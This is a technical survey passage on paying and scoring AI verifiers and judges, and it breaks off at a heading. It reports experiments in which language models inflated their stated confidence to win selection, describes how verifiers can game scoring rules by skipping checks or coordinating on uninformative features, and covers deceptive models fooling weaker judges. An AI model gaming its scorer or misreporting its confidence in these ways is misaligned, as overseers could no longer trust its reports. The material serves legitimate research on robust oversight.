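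To prove this, take any universal rule and two patterns of signals, A and B, that graders could report truthfully in equilibrium. Suppose every grader earns at least as high a reward under A as under B, and some earn a higher one. Consider a class in which careful reading produces pattern B and counting grammatical errors produces pattern A. The scorer sees only the reports and can't tell whether they are about quality or grammar, so the students do better by reporting on grammar. If no such pair of patterns exists, honest grading can't Pareto dominate reporting a second signal either.

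The second theorem also accounts for the effort of reading. The two signals can now have identical patterns, so that reporting either one earns the same payment. Since reading takes effort and counting grammar errors doesn't, every student is better off reporting on grammar.

These theorems show that every universal rule has bad settings, but not that every class is a bad setting. Honest grading can still be a student's best option if careful reading happens to produce a pattern of grades that earns enough extra reward to make up for the effort. A teacher who knows what pattern to expect from careful reading could also use a rule that isn't universal.

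It is also uncertain whether graders would coordinate on a signal that takes no effort to observe. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed: several experiments found truthful reports under peer prediction, and one found that participants colluded on uninformative reports. The class with the inflated grades shows that students will coordinate on a constant grade, which is easier than coordinating on a feature of each essay. De Alfaro and colleagues consider coordination on such a feature highly implausible because students whose essays would get arbitrarily low grades would object.

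This objection has less force for code verifiers, which usually have no stake in the programs they fail. They also don't need to agree perfectly about the free feature. In the example, basing verdicts on a feature that half of the programs have earns the same reward as honest checking if the two verifiers agree about the feature on 68% of programs.

### How often the scorer has to check

Gao and colleagues then give the scorer limited access to trusted reports, such as grades from a teaching assistant. In their simpler mechanism, the scorer checks each task with probability p. It pays the grader according to how well their report matches the trusted one on a checked task, and a constant amount on an unchecked task. Wright, Leyton-Brown and another colleague had already studied such a system in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well.

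The constant payment doesn't depend on the report, so it has no effect on what a grader does. Making an effort pays off if the expected gain from the checks covers the cost:

p × (payment for an honest report - best payment without effort) ≥ cost of effort

Under the balanced payment from the previous section, the running example's verifier earns 1.6 per checked program by examining the code and reporting what it finds, and 1.0 by any strategy that ignores the code, a difference of 0.6. If examining a program costs 0.02 in the same units, the minimum checking probability is 0.02/0.6, or 1/30. The scorer therefore needs labels for a little over 33 programs in every 1,000. At exactly 1/30, the expected gain from examining a program equals its cost, so the scorer should check slightly more often.

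The gain under the balanced payment always equals J, so the minimum rate of checks is the cost divided by J. Weaker verifiers need more checks because their reports improve less when they examine the program. Shen and colleagues measured a J of 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort and 0.16 for Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort. At the same cost of 0.02, a verifier with the first value would need checks on about one program in 25, and a verifier with the second would need them on one in eight.

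Mistakes in the trusted reports have a similar effect. If the trusted report came from a second verifier with the same error rates as the first, the gain from honest checking on a balanced batch would fall from 0.6 to 0.375, and the minimum rate would rise to about one in 19.

The scorer can also lower the spot-check rate by paying more, since doubling every payment halves the rate. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards cost the scorer nothing, as with grades or points, and count only the cost of the trusted reports. A company that pays verifiers in money would have to weigh the cost of larger payments against that of more trusted reports.

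The scorer can also save labels by letting the checking rate depend on the report. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies a system that pays a fixed reward for matching the teaching assistant and nothing for unchecked reports. Suppose the reward is 1, the cost of effort is 0.02, and the trusted grader has the same error rates as the running example's verifier. On a balanced batch, a uniform checking rate would have to be 20%. The scorer could instead check about 9% of the "pass" reports and 13% of the "fail" reports, or 10.7% of all reports.

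The saving arises because both this verifier and the trusted grader say "pass" more often than "fail". With a fixed reward and a uniform checking rate, always saying "pass" is therefore the best strategy for a verifier that makes no effort. Checking "fail" reports more often removes this advantage, as does the balanced payment, which pays more for the rarer label. So when several students grade the same essay, the scorer should sometimes leave a student unchecked even though a trusted grade is available. Zarkoob and colleagues show that always using the available grade would increase the total amount of trusted grading.

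### Adding peer payments to the spot checks

The alternative mechanism makes the same spot checks but replaces the constant payment on unchecked tasks with a peer payment. One might expect this to reduce the number of checks, because the graders' reports also contain information. Gao and colleagues prove that it can't do so if two conditions hold when effort is free and there are no checks:

- Relying on the free signal is an equilibrium.
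- This equilibrium pays every grader at least as much as honest grading.

Both conditions hold in the example with agreement beyond chance. The peer payment on unchecked programs is 0.50 if both verifiers use the free feature and 0.18 if both examine the code. If the scorer checks a share p of the programs and uses the balanced payment on those, each verifier's average earnings are:

- for honest checking by both: 1.6p + 0.18(1 - p) - 0.02
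- for using the free feature by both: 1.0p + 0.50(1 - p)

Honest checking earns more only if p is above 0.37, about 11 times the minimum rate of the simpler mechanism. The spot checks now have to make up for both the cost of examining the code and the 0.32 that honest verifiers lose on each unchecked program.

The scorer could instead try to eliminate the free-feature equilibrium, so that a verifier would gain by examining the code even while the other relies on the feature. Here that requires an even higher spot-check rate, with p above 0.47, because a lone honest verifier earns nothing from the peer payment and gives up 0.50 on each unchecked program.

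The general proof covers the same two cases, in which graders switch to the free signal alone or together. In both, under the stated conditions, honest graders never earn more on unchecked tasks than those who use the free signal. The incentive from spot checks must therefore cover at least the cost of effort, which is all it has to cover under the simpler mechanism. Smaller peer payments bring the required check rate closer to 1/30, but never below it.

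Gao and colleagues verify the conditions for every universal peer-prediction rule they knew of, including rules that also require graders to predict each other's reports. In doing so, they assume that the free signal takes each possible value equally often. They argue that graders can always construct such a signal, for example by applying a hash function (a fixed calculation that turns text into a seemingly random number) to the object's description. The journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019), has a milder title but still claims that the simpler mechanism needs less access to ground truth.

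The simpler mechanism also gives a stronger guarantee. At or above its minimum rate, honest checking is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each verifier whatever the others do. With peer payments, a rate of 0.37 makes honest checking pay better than the free feature only if everyone checks honestly. Between 0.37 and 0.47, verifiers that already rely on the feature gain nothing by switching alone. This matters to a company that uses verifiers from several suppliers, because no supplier can be sure that the others' products examine the code.

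The case against peer payments depends on the free signal. If the verifiers in the example had no feature to coordinate on, paying for agreement beyond chance would earn them 0.18 for honest checking and 0 for ignoring the code. Honest checking would then be the best equilibrium without any labels, provided it cost less than 0.18. Comparisons of peer prediction with spot checks also depend on the measure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found that earlier measures gave different and sometimes contradictory results, and proposed a common scale. Researchers have since tried peer methods on language models, but the theorem covers only settings that meet its conditions.

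### Assumptions behind the minimum rate

Gao and colleagues assume that graders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average earnings. At a checking rate of 1/30, a verifier performs an average of 30 examinations for each one that affects its payment. A person or company that dislikes uncertain income might need a higher checking rate or larger payments. In training, rare checks also make it harder to detect the benefit of examining, as an unbalanced probe set does.

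The trusted reports can be noisy, but they must be unbiased. A teaching assistant who sometimes misjudges an essay only weakens the incentive to grade honestly, but one who consistently favors neat formatting would reward students for grading the formatting. Similarly, a test suite that rejects valid programs for using an unexpected function name would reward verifiers for rejecting them too.

The model also assumes that every task takes the same effort. If one program takes five times as much work to examine as the others, a verifier who is checked with probability 1/30 would do better to skip it. In the running example, a program that costs 0.10 to examine needs a checking probability of 1/6.

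Finally, graders must not be able to predict which tasks the scorer will check. The scorer can ensure this by choosing the tasks at random after receiving the reports. A scorer with ready-made probes can instead mix them in with the ordinary tasks if the verifier can't recognise them, and p is then the share of tasks that are probes.

### Planted flags and the verifier's dilemma

Distributed computing researchers have developed another way to pay for effort. Their systems pay strangers to run computations and others to check the results. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) describe the resulting "verifier's dilemma" in *It Takes Two*. If the checks work, nobody who wants to maximise profit will cheat. But if nobody cheats, a verifier can save money by reporting "success" without checking, and once all verifiers do this, cheating becomes profitable again.

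They prove that no payment rule can make it an equilibrium for both sides to be consistently honest if checking has a cost, honest work always passes, and verifiers report only success or failure. When everyone else is honest, a real check always ends in "success", so a verifier can skip the check, report "success" and receive the same payment without the cost.

As the programs they judge improve, code verifiers face a similar problem. Suppose a verifier detects every bug, never raises a false alarm, and earns 1 for each bug it finds. If examining a program costs 0.02, checking is worthwhile only when more than 2% of the programs are faulty. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves the corresponding result for outsourced training of machine-learning models. For any fixed reward for catching cheats, there is a rate of cheating below which a verifier earns most by not checking.

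One solution is to add errors deliberately. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, propose this for TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations from the Ethereum blockchain. They reject paying for each check, because the verifier could collect the payment without doing the work. They also reject paying only for errors found, because verifiers won't look if they don't expect any errors. TrueBit therefore forces the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer about once in 1,000 tasks, and pays a jackpot to verifiers who report it.

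Each jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that found nothing. If a check costs 0.02 and one task in 1,000 has a forced error, the jackpot would have to be at least 20. The person doing the computation commits to a right and a wrong answer before learning which one to submit, so the customer can still get the right one. Verifiers don't learn whether an error was forced until they have decided whether to report it. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these jackpots the system's "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win them without checking. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping forced errors and jackpots. Instead, several people would each compute and submit an answer, and a dispute procedure would follow if the answers differed.

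A flag can be valid work instead of an error. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, the person training the model divides the work into stages and secretly runs some of them with one of two alternative random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training data. These stages are still valid, so the flags don't damage the model. A verifier repeats a sample of stages with the normal seed. If a result doesn't match, the verifier tries an alternative seed to identify the flag. It earns a reward for naming the right flag and pays a larger penalty for naming the wrong one, so guessing between the two loses money on average.

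If 20% of the stages contain flags, the reward for each flag must be more than 11 times the cost of repeating a stage. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) use a similar scheme in *SEDULity* and calculate that the percentage increase in stages a verifier has to repeat equals the percentage of stages that are flagged, which would be 20% here.

Someone still has to decide who is right when a verifier's report differs from the flag on record. *It Takes Two* handles this without a trusted party by combining flags with peer prediction. The scorer knows how often flags occur, so the rule isn't universal and the impossibility theorems don't directly apply. But the rule's guarantees for each verifier assume that the others are honest, so honest checking is an equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. Zhao and colleagues reject the determinant payment from the previous section because it also pays in full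 for reversed reports.

For code, a planted bug is a probe whose label is "incorrect". A harmless flag could be a value that the verifier has to report and that a correct program outputs only after a long calculation on a given input. This would reward verifiers for running code, which the review agents tested by Yang and colleagues rarely did. However, a verifier could run the program, report the value and then pass the program without checking its other outputs, so the scorer would still need labelled probes to reward correct verdicts.

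## From a few probes to many verifiers: Deep Bayesian Trust and shared errors

A scorer who pays many verifiers based on their answers to labelled probes must give probes to every one. Reusing the same probes makes them easier to recognise, and preparing new ones for each verifier takes more labels. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) propose giving probes to only a few participants and working out the accuracy of the others from tasks they share with someone already scored. Their participants are crowd workers (people paid to answer small questions online), but the method also applies to verifiers that answer "pass" or "fail".

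### How scores pass along a chain

For code verifiers, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The scorer obtains labels for a small set of programs.
2. A few verifiers each receive a batch that mixes the labelled programs with new ones.
3. The scorer estimates each verifier's sensitivity and specificity from the labelled programs and pays it accordingly.
4. If a verifier's reports carry any information about correctness, the scorer puts its reports on the new programs into a pool, along with its estimated rates.
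5. The next verifiers receive batches that mix programs from the pool with more new ones. The scorer infers their rates by comparing their reports with those of the earlier verifier, called the peer, and then pays them and adds their reports to the pool.

The last step repeats until every program has enough verdicts. Each verifier earns β times its Youden's J, where the constant β sets the size of the payments. The scorer can use a peer's reports even if they are inaccurate or untruthful, as long as their J isn't zero.

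Suppose half the programs are correct and the scorer has already measured the running example's verifier (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7). As before, a program is correct with probability 0.75 after a "pass" and 0.125 after a "fail". A second verifier judges the same programs, for which the scorer has no labels. It passes 65% of the programs that the first verifier passed and 27.5% of those that the first failed.

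Let s be the share of correct programs that the second verifier passes, and f the share of incorrect ones. Then:

0.65 = 0.75s + 0.25f

0.275 = 0.125s + 0.875f

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.375 = 0.625(s - f), so s - f = 0.6. It follows that s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. The second verifier passes 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, so its J is also 0.6 and it earns as much as the first.

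The inferred rates are less precise than measured ones. The standard error of the second verifier's J would be about 0.15 if it were measured on 30 labelled programs, half of them correct. It is about 0.27 when J is inferred from 30 shared programs, even if the scorer knows the first verifier's rates exactly. Matching the precision of measured rates therefore takes about 3.5 times as many shared programs, but these need only verdicts.

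### Incentives, fairness and experiments

Goel and Faltings prove that truthful reporting is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do. For this to hold for a code verifier, its J must be positive when it examines the code, βJ must exceed the cost of examining a batch, and the verifier must follow the same strategy on every task in the batch. The proof also assumes a very large number of shared tasks. Under these conditions, a verifier that ignores the code earns 0 on average, and one that reverses its verdicts loses money.

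The chain also handles the free feature from the previous section, provided the feature is unrelated to correctness. A first-round verifier that only reports whether programs have comments gets a J of 0 on the labelled programs, so it earns nothing and stays out of the pool. A later verifier that does the same also earns nothing, as long as its peer's verdicts don't depend on comments.

The paper's second claim is that Deep Bayesian Trust is fair because a verifier's average payment does not depend on its peer. When verifiers are paid for agreement beyond chance, on balanced programs with independent errors, each earns half the product of the two verifiers' J values. A verifier with J = 0.6 earns 0.18 with an equally good peer but only 0.06 with a peer whose J is 0.2. Deep Bayesian Trust divides out the peer's J, so the verifier earns 0.6β on average with either peer, though its payment varies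 more from batch to batch with the weaker one.

Goel and Faltings simulated hiring 5, 25, 125 and 625 workers in successive rounds to answer questions with two possible answers. Each worker was equally likely to report truthfully, answer without regard to the question, or reverse every answer. Average payments were positive for truthful workers, close to zero for those who ignored the question and negative for those who reversed their answers. This held even when only the first five workers answered tasks with known answers, and there were only 30 of those tasks. But Goel and Faltings drew each worker's mistakes independently, so they didn't test what happens when workers tend to make the same mistakes.

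Goel and Faltings also ran a small study, which they call preliminary, with 129 workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read paragraphs that mixed sentences from several news stories and said whether there were fewer than three stories. One group was told how the payment rule worked, and the other was told only that there would be a performance bonus. The average accuracy per worker was 79.17% in the first group and 70.86% in the second, and the first group spent more time on the tasks. The gap was smaller when accuracy was averaged over responses instead of workers, at 79.17% against 75.69%. The first group's 720 responses came in batches of 80, so if each person did one batch, that group had only nine people.

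### A bug that both verifiers miss

The two equations assume that the second verifier is equally likely to pass a correct program whether or not the first one passed it, and likewise for an incorrect program. This means the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent given the program's label.

Suppose that 20% of the incorrect programs contain a bug that both verifiers always miss, while each verifier's rates stay the same. In a batch of 1,000 programs, 100 of the 500 incorrect ones have this bug. The first verifier still passes 150 incorrect programs: these 100 and 50 others. The second still passes 100, exactly the ones with the shared bug. The table shows how many programs the second verifier passes.

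| | Of the 600 that the first passes | Of the 400 that the first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 390 (65%) | 110 (27.5%) |
| Shared bug | 460 (76.7%) | 40 (10%) |

Putting the new percentages into the same equations gives s = 1.03 and f = -0.03, which would mean that the second verifier passes 103% of correct programs and -3% of incorrect ones. Its J is 1.07 instead of 0.6, so it would earn more than a verifier that never makes a mistake.

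Shared blind spots look like skill because the scorer sees only that the two verifiers tend to pass the same programs, not whether both recognise correct code or both overlook the same bug. The equations assume that the verifiers' errors are independent, so they treat all of the agreement as evidence of recognising correct code. Because of the shared bug, both verifiers pass 100 of the incorrect programs, rather than the 30 expected with independent errors, and the 70 extra agreements raise the second verifier's score.

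The size of the error depends on how much more often the verifiers err together than they would by chance. Among incorrect programs, this excess is:

c0 = P(both pass | incorrect) - P(first passes | incorrect) × P(second passes | incorrect)

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the same expression to define error correlation between two judges. If c1 is the corresponding quantity for correct programs, then on a balanced batch:

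inferred J of the second = true J of the second + 2(c0 + c1) / J of the first

In the example, c0 is 0.20 - 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.14 and c1 is 0, so the inferred J is too high by 0.47.

The formula divides by the first verifier's J, so a weak peer magnifies the error. Suppose 55% of correct programs and 45% of incorrect ones have comments. A first-round verifier that reports only whether a program has comments has a J of 0.1, which is enough to enter the pool. If a later verifier reports the same feature, the equations give it a J of 10. An honest verifier whose errors are unrelated to comments would get its true J of 0.6. A scorer using this method should therefore accept only peers with a high J, which is stricter than the paper's rule.

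A rate above 100% at least alerts the scorer to a problem, but smaller shared errors can produce believable results. For example, the verifier described in an earlier section catches 95% of obvious bugs and 45% of subtle ones. Suppose the second verifier catches 95% and 65%, the two kinds of bug are equally common, and the verifiers' errors are independent within each kind. The verifiers still tend to miss the same programs, because both catch fewer of the subtle bugs. The equations then give pass rates of 86% and 14% instead of the true 80% and 20%. In an earlier version of their paper, Goel and Faltings state explicitly that their proof assumes shared tasks of similar difficulty.

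The mistake also affects verifiers further along the chain. The second verifier enters the pool with a J of 0.725 instead of 0.6. If a third verifier has a true J of 0.6 and its errors are independent of the second's, the scorer infers a J of only 0.50. The scorer therefore overpays the verifier that shares its peer's weaknesses and underpays the independent one that follows, so the fairness guarantee fails too.

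### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models share many errors in the tasks that researchers have measured. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine models on about 1,000 items in a text-classification task. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

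effective number = k / [1 + (k - 1) × average correlation]

For k = 9 judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones by the same formula. The correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial models, even when they came from different companies.

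These figures come from other tasks, but they are large enough to matter. If the errors of the two code verifiers in the example had a correlation of 0.21 among correct programs and also among incorrect ones, the second verifier's inferred J would be 0.81 instead of 0.6. A correlation of 0.39 would raise it to about 1, the value for a perfect verifier.

Choosing different kinds of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make decisions and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include similar training, unstated conventions in the labels and a tendency to read instructions literally, but the data couldn't separate them.

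A judge can also share errors with the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. Some judges significantly overrated models from their own developer. In code review, this would mean a verifier passes a bug because it would have written the same one.

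In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each output. Knight and Leveson found that versions written independently by people often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs from 23 language models in three programming languages and also found overlapping failures, although units of several versions were still more reliable on average than single programs. But two models that write the same bug don't necessarily overlook the same bug when they review code.

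The closest measurement for code judges comes from Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*. Rajan built four checkers, for correctness, security, performance and style, and found correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 between pairs of their scores on 99 programs. However, the checkers use fixed rules and were designed to look for different problems, so they may share fewer errors than language models that read code for the same purpose.

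Rajan also didn't separate correct programs from buggy ones, and acknowledges that the figures therefore can't verify conditional independence. Two good verifiers should agree fairly often because both respond to correctness. In the example with independent errors, for instance, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.37. A lower correlation can mean that the checkers detect little, and three of Rajan's four checkers had an accuracy of about 21% or less on their own. No published study appears to report how strongly language models' errors correlate in code review when correct and buggy programs are analyzed separately.

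A scorer could measure this by giving two verifiers the same labelled probes. With 100 incorrect programs, the verifiers in the example would both miss about 6 if their errors were independent and about 20 if they shared the bug, a difference that is easy to detect. But once a verifier has judged 100 labelled programs of each kind, the scorer can calculate its rates directly and no longer needs the chain. The chain still saves labelled probes only if the scorer can measure shared errors for a few verifiers and assume that others of the same type behave similarly.

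### Scoring without any labels

Sometimes the scorer has no labels. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) argue that this will become common as models take on work that people can't reliably check. The usual alternative is to have another model judge the answers, but a model stronger than the judge can learn to deceive it.

Their method uses a small language model, called the expert, to measure how much one participant's answer helps to predict another's:

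score = log P(other answer | this answer) - log P(other answer)

This has the same form as the earlier information payment, with another participant's answer in place of the label, so the expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium with the highest possible expected payoff. If the group is large and varied, honest answers still form an approximate equilibrium even when those beliefs differ.

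In the main training experiment, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy on questions from 85 subject areas. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model was less effective.

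Small experts were also good at distinguishing honest participants from deceptive ones. Ordinary model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but the peer method still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert must rely more on the answer it is given, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and receives a lower score.

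Predictability is still different from correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, -0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and -0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Averaging over whole subjects gave stronger correlations, but they were positive in mathematics (0.80) and negative in general knowledge (-0.56). When at least half of the participants were deceptive, one expert rewarded deception over honesty, though a smaller expert was more resistant to deception. The researchers list collusion as an unsolved problem. None of these experiments tested code.

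*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used three models of about 7 billion parameters to judge another model's answers. The judges were rewarded with the determinant payment described earlier, applied to pairs of judges instead of a judge and a label. Over ten rounds, the judges adjusted their reports to increase their rewards, but the underlying models did not change. A majority vote decided the result. The table compares the vote's accuracy with the best alternative's on four sets of questions.

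| Question set | Best alternative | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

On ARC-Challenge, the judges' individual accuracies rose from 57%, 60% and 83% to between 85% and 87%. The weaker judges probably improved by moving towards their peers' verdicts, since the procedure gave them no labels. That helps when the peers are right, but it would spread an error that most of the judges shared.

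The theory behind these rewards assumes conditional independence. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the judges run and process their inputs separately. This separation prevents the judges from copying each other, but they could still have learned the same mistakes in training. One of the three judges was the same Qwen model that produced the answers, and another was built on a Qwen model.

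Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two responses have the same source, such as the same document, instead of asking which is better. The score is the model's Youden's J on this question. This score distinguished faithful responses from problematic ones better than model judges did when the researchers altered the responses to fool the evaluator. They acknowledge the method can fail if participants add shared content that isn't useful. For example, two code reviews that repeat the same irrelevant remark could score well.

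Only one of these label-free tests used code review, and its result was less favourable. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) tested a method in which each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method favours answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose one reviewer in three notices a subtle bug and knows that most others will miss it. "Fail" may then be more common than the group predicted, so the method can select it against the majority. This cannot happen if every reviewer misses the bug, because there is no minority that knows about it.

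Four language models judged 871 code review items, and every version of the method was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, a statistically significant difference. Liu blames shared pretraining for breaking conditional independence, and adds that language models aren't strategic agents and that their stated confidence isn't a consistent belief. The accuracy comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The method produced better probabilities, though, with a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) 21% to 32% lower than majority voting's.

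Label-free scores may therefore help rank models or adjust their confidence when nobody can supply labels, but they are weak grounds for paying a code verifier. Even supporters of these methods recommend some labels. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing candidates on a small labelled set to choose the expert, and Hossain and colleagues recommend such a set for finding errors that judges share. For code, a scorer can often create these labels by running tests, although the verifier and the test suite may also share errors.

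## Language models that gain from their own reports: the Audited Pivot Scoring experiments

The payment rules in the earlier sections assume that a verifier changes its reports to earn more, and that it gains nothing from its reports except the scorer's payment. Liu questioned the first assumption, noting that language models aren't strategic agents. The second assumption fails whenever the verifier benefits from a decision based on its report. For example, a developer might train a code-writing model and a verifier together and reward both whenever a user accepts the code.

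The experiments by Zhou and colleagues test both assumptions. The tasks were web retrieval and database diagnosis, so the results show how models respond to payoffs but not how well the models would grade code.

### What models report when selection pays

In the main test, six models (two copies each of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) answered each of 200 web-retrieval queries. Each model proposed search results and stated how likely they were to be relevant. The researchers froze the results, the evidence and this initial confidence, then asked for the confidence again using three prompts. One only repeated the question. Another offered a benefit for being selected, and the two models with the highest confidence were selected. The third kept that benefit and added a Brier score.

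| What the model could gain | Change in confidence from the neutral prompt | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible models that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral prompt) | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The last column covers models whose initial confidence was too low for selection. Nearly all of them reported enough confidence to be selected when selection was the only thing at stake. They received no new evidence, so the increase can't reflect a better-informed belief. The Brier score removed about two-thirds of the average increase, but half of these models still crossed the cutoff.

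The prompts only described payoffs, and nobody trained the models on those payoffs. Some models may have taken the mention of selection as a hint that the user wanted high confidence, rather than trying to earn more. Either behavior is a problem for a scorer who relies on the reports.

### Why a small exaggeration pays

The Brier score fails here because its penalty grows gradually, while the benefit of selection arrives all at once. If the scorer multiplies the Brier score by a weight η, a report that is d above the real belief loses ηd² on average. Suppose that the extra d is just enough to get the model selected, and that selection is worth B. The exaggeration is then profitable whenever:

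B > ηd²

A model believes its answer is right with probability 0.60, and the cutoff is 0.65. With η = 1, reporting 0.65 incurs a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025, so a benefit of 0.1 is 40 times the penalty. Raising η to 40 would remove this model's incentive to exaggerate, but a model with a belief of 0.64 would still lose only 0.004 by reporting 0.65. However large η is, a model whose belief is just below the cutoff can still gain by exaggerating.

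In the web-retrieval experiments, B and η were both 1. Since d can't be more than 1, exaggerating raised a model's payoff in nearly every case where a higher report could secure selection. A model that maximised its stated payoff would therefore have crossed the cutoff nearly every time, even with the Brier score. About half of the eligible models didn't. They may have misjudged the payoffs, or the mention of an accuracy score may have made them more cautious. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

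### How the mechanism removes the incentive

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule called the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. Suppose two coding agents each submit a patch for the same bug and state the probability that it is correct. A user will merge the patch with the higher probability. The first agent believes that its patch is correct with probability 0.60, and the second reports 0.70. The rule then works as follows:

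1. The scorer deducts from the selected agent exactly what selection is worth to it. Selection now has no value in itself.
2. After receiving the reports, the scorer checks each patch with a fixed probability, including the patch that the user rejected. It divides any payment based on a check by that probability. If it checks 30% of patches, a score of 0.9 becomes a payment of 3 for a checked patch and 0 for an unchecked one, so the average is still 0.9.
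3. The selected agent earns 1 if its patch is correct, and pays a charge equal to the value that its rivals lost because of it. Here the charge is 0.70, the reported chance that the displaced patch was correct.
4. Each agent also earns a Brier score for its reported probability.

If the first agent exaggerates by reporting 0.75, its expected reward for a correct patch is 0.60, but the mechanism deducts 0.70 for displacing its rival, a net loss of 0.10. It would gain from selection only if its patch were more likely to be correct than the one it displaced. The first three steps alone would give it the same payoff for reporting 0.10 or 0.60, since neither gets it selected. The Brier score makes 0.60 the best report, and the exaggeration lowers the agent's expected payoff by a further 0.15², or 0.0225.

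The paper proves that an agent's single best report is the truthful one, whatever the other agents report. The deduction and the Brier score are enough to guarantee this, as Boutilier showed in 2011. The displacement charge increases the loss from exaggerating, in this case from 0.0225 to 0.1225, which matters if agents calculate their payoffs imprecisely. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs in a simulation, a report changed the selection in 18.6% of cases without the charge and 11.2% with it.

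Checking less often doesn't change the average payment, but it makes individual payments more erratic. With a 10% checking rate, the variance of payments was 15 times its level under full checking on the web queries and 30 times on the database tasks. At that rate, the scorer checked none of the six agents in just over half of the rounds.

A scorer can reduce this noise by giving a constant reward on every task and, on checked tasks, adding the difference between the actual score and that constant, divided by the checking probability. The running example's verifier earns an average Brier reward of 0.84 on balanced probes. If the scorer checks 10% of tasks and divides the whole reward by 0.1, the variance is 6.9. If it gives 0.84 on every task and divides only the difference by 0.1, the variance is 0.54. The average reward for every report stays the same, so the incentives do too.

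### What models did with a table of payoffs

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with the full mechanism, the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report, calculated from their initial confidence. The tool didn't mark the best report, and each model chose its own. The experiments didn't test whether models report truthfully under the full mechanism without the tool.

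| Payment rule | Eligible models that crossed the cutoff | Average distance from initial confidence | Queries with the correct selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, benefit not deducted | 75.3% | 0.325 | 0% |
| Brier score, benefit deducted | 2.1% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.8% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

(A selection is correct here if it has the same two models, in the same order, as a selection based on their initial confidence.)

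With this aid, a model only had to find the largest number in a list. The low rates in the last two rows therefore show that models usually choose the option with the highest displayed payoff, not that they can work out why honest reporting gives the highest payoff. The simpler rule without the displacement charge produced more correct selections than the full mechanism.

The first row suggests that a flawed rule works less well when models have help calculating their payoffs. When models had a tool to look up the payoffs, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the Brier score, compared with 51.6% without it. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the tool may not account for the whole increase. But a scorer shouldn't rely on models failing to notice when exaggerating would raise their payoff. Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect to the tool, even on a model that can't calculate its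 payoffs.

In the database experiment, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 faults in PostgreSQL and competed for two places. An optimiser chose the reports that maximised each agent's payoff, so the results show what perfectly strategic agents would do. The selection met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases under the Brier score without the deduction, and in 90.7% under the full mechanism.

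A verifier that gives accurate probabilities under a neutral prompt may not do so when it can gain from the result. In a simulation of the web task, DeepSeek's initial confidence was much more accurate than that of the Qwen models. Yet under the Brier score without the deduction, the payoff-maximising reports were on average 0.668 away from DeepSeek's initial confidence and about 0.2 away from the Qwen models'. The researchers caution that the difference partly reflects how far each model started from the cutoff.

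The deduction also has to be accurate. If the benefit of selection was 5% larger or smaller than the scorer assumed, the share of correct selections in the simulation fell from 100% to 46.5% under the full mechanism and to about 15% without the displacement charge. The guarantee also assumes that agents don't collude, care only about their average payment in the current round, and can't change their answers in response to the payment rule.

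### Raising the cutoff

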